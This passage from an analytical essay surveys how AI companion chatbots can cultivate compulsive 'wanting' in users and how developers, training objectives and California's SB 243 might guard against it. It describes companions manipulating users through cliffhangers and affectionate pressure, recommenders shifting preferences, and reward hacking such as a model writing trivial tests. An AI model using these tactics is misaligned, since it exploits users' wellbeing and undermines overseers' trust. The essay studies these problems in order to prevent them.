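| After a month's break | No | Yes | Yes, if her new beliefs outlast the craving |
| By someone with no stake | No | Yes | Less certain |
| After seeing how the want arose | No | Yes | Could go either way |

Asking before first use is easy, and this chatbot can't yet have influenced the answer, though an earlier one may have. But new users don't know what they are being asked about. Watson remarks that someone who has never craved tobacco would find nothing more incomprehensible than finishing a fine meal by inhaling smoke. People are just as ignorant of harmless pleasures they haven't tried. Tom might have installed the app to practise his Spanish and laughed at the idea of a companion. If the company held everyone to their first answer, nobody could acquire a taste they hadn't planned on, and a person whose circumstances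 changed, through a bereavement for instance, would be stuck with an outdated answer.

A break is meant to produce Watson's cool moment. He describes desires that make a person think something worthwhile only while the craving lasts. A month away should expose these desires, but it won't help much with Ruth if her beliefs no longer depend on the craving. A break can also lead a person to underrate a companion because they are out of the mood for it, just as people who have just eaten tend to underrate dinner.

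Breaks are also harder on users than the other checks. Lonely people would lose their companionship for a month, and some of them might be at risk without it. If the break is voluntary, the most attached users will refuse, so the company will learn mainly about the users who least needed the test.

When the companion asks whether the user wants to want it, an honest answer may feel like an insult. A researcher or therapist can ask without that awkwardness, but this costs money and means telling a stranger about very private conversations. An independent questioner is also hard to find. Ruth's sister has a stake because she would like her evenings back. A therapist may think all AI companionship is unhealthy. Another company's chatbot has less reason to defend the companion, but chatbots tend to side with the user, so it might agree with whatever Ruth said first.

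The remaining option is to ask whether the user endorses the process as well as the result, which is close to Christman's condition. The company could show Ruth that the app broke off a story on 40 evenings, and that she came back the next day after 32 of them but after only half of the other evenings. It could put the companion's remarks about love and missing it side by side. Then it could ask whether she is happy to have been influenced in this way.

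This is probably the most useful check for someone like her, because it gives her new information instead of repeating a question she has already answered. Tom knew about the stories and didn't mind, so the check shouldn't affect him.

Showing users what a system did to influence them can still fail to expose a created want. Ruth may reply that the companion did these things because it cares about her, if that is what she has learned to think. A log of messages also can't show how they combined to change her beliefs. Explaining a cliffhanger may spoil it for people who liked it, and companies will be reluctant to publish a record of what they do to bring users back.

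Suppose Ruth sees all this and still says yes. A developer who kept asking until she gave a different answer would not be respecting her reflection. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu raise a similar worry about drugs. On their liberal account, which Stephen Kershnar outlines on the discussion page *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. This seems too sceptical about Maya, who has said what she would prefer and twice tried to act on it. It is more convincing about Ruth, since an outsider who overrules her is relying on a theory about how her want arose, against everything she says.

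The two possible mistakes also cause different harms. Ruth may lose years of evenings if the company wrongly trusts her. If it wrongly distrusts Tom, it takes away something he has thought about and values, and tells him he isn't competent to judge his own life. With this much uncertainty, it makes sense to prefer responses that are easy to reverse. Turning off the unfinished stories unless Ruth asks for them would impose less on her than limiting her conversations.

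### Reliance that a person would endorse

At least one developer has written a version of this test into its instructions for a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It continues, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

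The document's example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

Another passage nearly draws the distinction between wanting and valuing. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and observes that we return to such friends because they add something real to our lives, not out of compulsion. The document also warns against paternalism and against Claude imposing its own idea of what is good for people.

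This standard is stricter than asking users whether they are satisfied, because it depends on what a person *would* endorse. In most conversations, Claude will have to work that out with little knowledge of the user's life and no way to arrange a month's break. The passage doesn't specify whether it means what the user would endorse now or what they would have endorsed before the reliance began. It is also a statement of aims, so it can't show how Claude behaves. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place a month before Anthropic published the passage.

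A later passage on manipulation partly fills the gap. Under it, influence is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or expects the person to be upset on learning of it. This test is about the process of influence, so it doesn't depend on what the user has come to approve of. Ruth's companion might well pass the reliance test, since she endorses her reliance on it, but it would fail the manipulation test if its makers would rather she never found out why it kept telling her that missing it was a sign of love.

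## Training objectives and safeguards that could prevent it

Anthropic's instructions for Claude can leave open which version of a user, before or after the AI changed them, has to endorse their reliance. A training objective has to settle this because it scores every conversation, and Ruth would have scored hers differently before her companion changed her. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of settling it and found a serious flaw in each.

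### Whose preferences count

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them change. At each step the person is in a *cognitive state*, θ, which includes any tastes, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge the system. When the system takes an action *a* in situation *s*, the chance of reaching a new situation s′ with a changed person θ′ is

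T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and the reward for that step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on which version of the person does the judging.

Suppose Ruth's companion can either finish its story or break it off on each of ten evenings. To use invented numbers, she would at first score a finished story 5 and an unfinished one 2. The first unfinished story changes her permanently, so from the next evening she scores a finished story 4 and an unfinished one 8. If finishing every story counts as leaving her alone, the eight objectives give these totals.

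| Objective | Whose preferences judge each evening | Always finish | Always break off | Companion's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ruth's on that evening | 50 | 74 | Break off |
| Final | Ruth's at the end | 50 | 80 | Break off |
| Initial | Ruth's at the start | 50 | 20 | Finish |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had if left alone | 50 | 20 | Finish |
| Constrained real-time | Ruth's on that evening, but the companion may not change them | 50 | Not allowed | Finish |
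| Myopic | Ruth's tonight, ignoring all later evenings | 5 | 2 | Finish |
| Privileged | Those the designer thinks correct | 50 or 40 | 20 or 80 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of Ruth, none of whom may lose | 50 | Not allowed | Finish |

Under the real-time objective, a poor evening that leads to nine very good ones scores 74 in total (2 + 9 × 8). Recommenders trained for long-term engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human feedback to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

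Using Ruth's initial preferences looks safer, but the result depends on when the company records them. If that happened after she had changed, the companion would break off every story, and would keep doing so even if she later changed her mind. This objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him working as one.

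The five of the eight objectives that protect Ruth would also have kept Tom from a habit he values, because his scores could be exactly the same as hers. Carroll and colleagues make this point by keeping the mathematics of an example but changing its story, so that the same influence can seem welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise concludes that developers need to understand why a preference changed before they can decide whether to follow it.

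Existing language models face a similar trade-off when they track what a user thinks. In *BeliefShift* (2026), a multi-session benchmark, GPT-4o followed users' real changes of mind but also drifted when there was no evidence of a change, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift but missed real changes. Both models are old, and the benchmark tests how models track users' beliefs, not how they influence them.

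A compromise would be to weigh together the values a person holds at different times. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites this proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. If Ruth's changed preferences get a weight of *w* and her original ones get 1 − *w*, a finished story scores 5 − *w* and an unfinished one scores 2 + 6*w*. Somebody still has to choose *w*, and the companion starts breaking off stories once it exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

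Carroll and colleagues themselves suggest the last objective in the table, which permits influence only if every version of the person would do at least as well as if the system had left them alone. It would let a companion teach Tom Spanish if both the old and the new Tom were glad of it. But in many of their examples it permits only inaction, and they think developers who get such a result should ask whether to build the system at all.

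Their model also falls short on cultivated wants because it gives each version of a person a single score, rather than scoring wanting and liking separately. It also can't directly represent a person's view about being changed, such as Maya's wish not to feel the pull. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) comes closer by dividing preferences into layers, from momentary urges through goals and identity to values. A developer could then, in principle, penalise a system for strengthening urges while still letting it affect values, though measuring each layer would be difficult.

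### Penalising predicted shifts

Developers who can't say which changes in users are good can still discourage large ones. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed forecasting, before release, how a recommender system would change its users.

They first train a neural network on records of what people saw and what they chose. The network infers each person's current preferences and predicts how these will move. The developer can then simulate the same people using a new recommender, and train it on a sum of three scores:

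engagement judged by current preferences + engagement judged by initial preferences + engagement judged by "natural" preferences.

Natural preferences are those the person would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that shifts people toward new preferences does well on the first score and badly on the other two. In a simulation with known rules for how users change, the penalty had a large effect.

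| Score | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept willingly. The improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the second recommender was trained on that sum.

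In a harder test of the method, the developer has to learn how users change. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one. When that recommender was trained on simulated users, its estimated total was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. A company relying on these estimates would have identified the worse recommender but badly underestimated how much worse it was.

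The method infers preferences from choices, so it can't distinguish between the two hypothetical users, whose records are identical. An assistant that hooked the first user would receive the same penalty as one that delighted the second.

Chatbots also need a different baseline, because a chatbot that replied at random would be useless. A randomised holdout could provide one. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's political views change after talking to a language model with how they change in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue together. The two kinds of change were positively correlated. This standard is more permissive because it allows people to change their minds for good reasons, but no such polls exist on whether to spend evenings with a companion chatbot.

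Models of users have improved since 2022. The user model in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicts several kinds of engagement, and its predictions kept getting better as the history it received grew from 10 to 150 past interactions. But a company could just as easily use such a model to find behaviour that brings people back as to penalise that behaviour.

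### Giving no credit for influence

A developer can stop rewarding a system for the benefits of change, instead of penalising the change itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like. The paper's main example is a user's preferences.

They illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, had developed as it would have under some default action. Pushing then earns nothing, because the score is calculated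 as if the person were still blocking the path, so the agent takes the long path.

The method works well on the invented hooking assistant if the developer can measure wanting. With wanting held at zero, the hooking assistant's return rate after 20 sessions is 30%, below the plain assistant's 40%, so training would favour the plain one. If the developer cannot separate wanting from liking and holds both at their starting values, the calculation also leaves out the fall in enjoyment. The hooking assistant then scores 50%, and training would favour it instead.

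Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, the recommender stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because even random recommendations changed readers somewhat.

The method therefore needs what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, which means that a system with no incentive to influence people is unlikely to harm them by accident. Conversation may not be stable. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without promoting any values or recommending an action. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, compared with a group that only read a fixed text written by AI.

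An even more awkward limitation for cultivated wants is that the news site experiment treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, which determines how often they use the site. The researchers assumed that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service, so the method left changes in loyalty alone by design. A companion trained this way could still earn reward by making people come back more, whether or not they enjoyed using it.

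When a system acts over many steps, developers cannot use experiments alone to measure the effect that the method needs, so they have to add assumptions or rely on a simulation. They must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is as much a moral choice as a technical one for a product that people use for comfort.

### Keeping return data out of training and launches

A simpler safeguard is to hide from training whether users came back. The system then can't earn anything directly by making them want to.

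*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on a language model. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, not on what actually happens later. A chatbot trained this way could be rewarded for leaving a story unfinished if a reviewer thought it was a good idea, but not because the user opened the app the next day.

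In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but wrote much better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests. The trick could reappear when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes, which is a good reason to keep data on users' return visits away from whoever scores the answers.

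MONA removes the reward only for plans that need more than one step. It can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer can earn approval. Its developers also advise against training today's systems this way, since it may keep a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand. They tested it on code, loan applications and a simple simulated environment, so its effect on users' wanting is unknown.

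*RLHS* (2025) addresses hasty approval by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. In three consultancy tasks, training on these later judgments produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, and satisfaction stayed high. The method might help someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with their sister. But it resembles judging by final preferences, so a simulated Ruth who had come to love her AI companion would approve of everything it had done.

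A company that hides return data from training can still favor systems that create wanting if it launches whichever version brings the most people back. Removing the data from both decisions still leaves some of this pressure, because other measures correlate with return. Suppose a company has ten candidates that differ in how much wanting they create, and picks the one that scores best on a measure whose correlation with wanting is ρ. If both the measure and wanting follow a normal distribution, the winner creates on average about 1.54ρ standard deviations more wanting than a typical candidate. With invented correlations of 0.6 for return and 0.3 for approval, the excess is 0.92 standard deviations when selecting on return and 0.46 when selecting on approval.

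In this example, the company halves the pressure. In practice, the reduction could be smaller if engineers choose their other measures based on how well they predict whether users return, as Meta's team partly did with hearts.

A company should keep its data on how often users return, because it needs the data to notice when people come back more but enjoy it less. A separate team could hold the data and have the power to block a launch but not to recommend one, so that a rise in return visits would never count in a candidate model's favour. A company that did this would lose sales if its competitors kept selecting models that increase return visits, so few companies seem likely to adopt it alone.

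### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

In autumn 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety tests, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model checks whether ChatGPT's answers break company policy on emotional dependence. The company made the test part of its pre-launch review with the *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

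OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better on emotional reliance than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests for users under 18. The largest improvements were on other subjects, such as eating disorders. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The card also describes the rules behind the tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, sets out principles for conversations with teenagers, and the company's safety policies turn them into specific rules. The model should not take part in romantic role-play with users believed to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. It should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships", whatever the user's age. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to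 take a break after long use.

These rules would probably have caught the companion that asked a woman why she was with someone else. But a model could follow all of them and still make people want the next conversation more, for instance by ending each chat with an interesting question.

OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The estimate covers users and not just the model's answers, but it might miss someone who opens the app thirty times a day and says nothing affectionate.

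*CoMPASS* (2026), a longer test built by outside researchers, has a language model play a user who becomes steadily more attached or dependent. The dependent user begins by asking "What should I do?" rather than asking for options. Later the user says the chatbot gives better guidance than people do, and asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable. Finally the user has trouble deciding anything without it and treats this as a good thing. In a control version, the user avoids becoming more attached or dependent.

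A benchmark that scripts the user's side of a whole conversation can reveal a chatbot that encourages dependence, which a test of single answers might miss. But the script makes the user dependent whatever the chatbot does, so the benchmark can't show whether the chatbot would have created the dependence itself.

### What the law in California requires

An early version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 243*. It would also have required regular third-party audits. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill.

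The version of 3 July 2025 still required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the floor analysis California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The law that the governor signed on 13 October contains neither duty. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must do the following:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human;
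- maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they handle suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no rule against dependence as such, and it would not stop a companion from breaking off its stories.

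The break reminder is the provision closest to the problem, but it responds to long sessions. A teenager who opens the app twenty times a day for ten minutes spends more than three hours on it and may never see a reminder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that, among the young adults in the study, how often they used a chatbot and how their use changed indicated dependence better than session length did.

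The abandoned duty on unpredictable rewards came much closer to Robinson and Berridge's theory, in which uncertainty strengthens the pull of a cue. It would have been hard to enforce, because a language model's replies always vary a little, and it would have allowed a reliably adoring companion. The duty not to encourage more use would have covered teasers more clearly.

The law's scope is also uncertain. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that this leaves it unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, which many people also use for companionship.

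### Measuring wanting or restricting behaviour

None of these safeguards measures wanting separately from liking. Two of the technical proposals could use such a measure if someone supplied one, and the rest restrict a system's behaviour or remove a reward.

| Safeguard | What it examines or changes | Relation to wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Shift penalty | Preferences inferred from choices | Mixes wanting with liking |
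| Path-specific objective | Whatever the developer marks as delicate | Can exclude wanting only if the developer can measure it |
| No return data in training or launches | What the company rewards | Weakens the incentive without measuring the result |
| OpenAI's reliance tests | The model's answers | Restrict encouragement of dependence |
| *CoMPASS* | Replies to a scripted user | Detects encouragement of dependence |
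| SB 243 as signed | Notices, safety protocols and sexual content | Restricts nothing that is known to build wanting |
| The duties dropped from SB 243 | Unpredictable rewards and encouragement of use | Would have restricted possible causes |

Restrictions on behaviour are practical because a company can check its logs for teasers today without settling what its users feel. But a system that is still rewarded when users return can learn a behaviour that isn't on the list, much as Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant learned a new tactic once lying no longer earned a reward. A ban on unfinished stories would probably work better if the company also stopped rewarding the system for the visits they produce.
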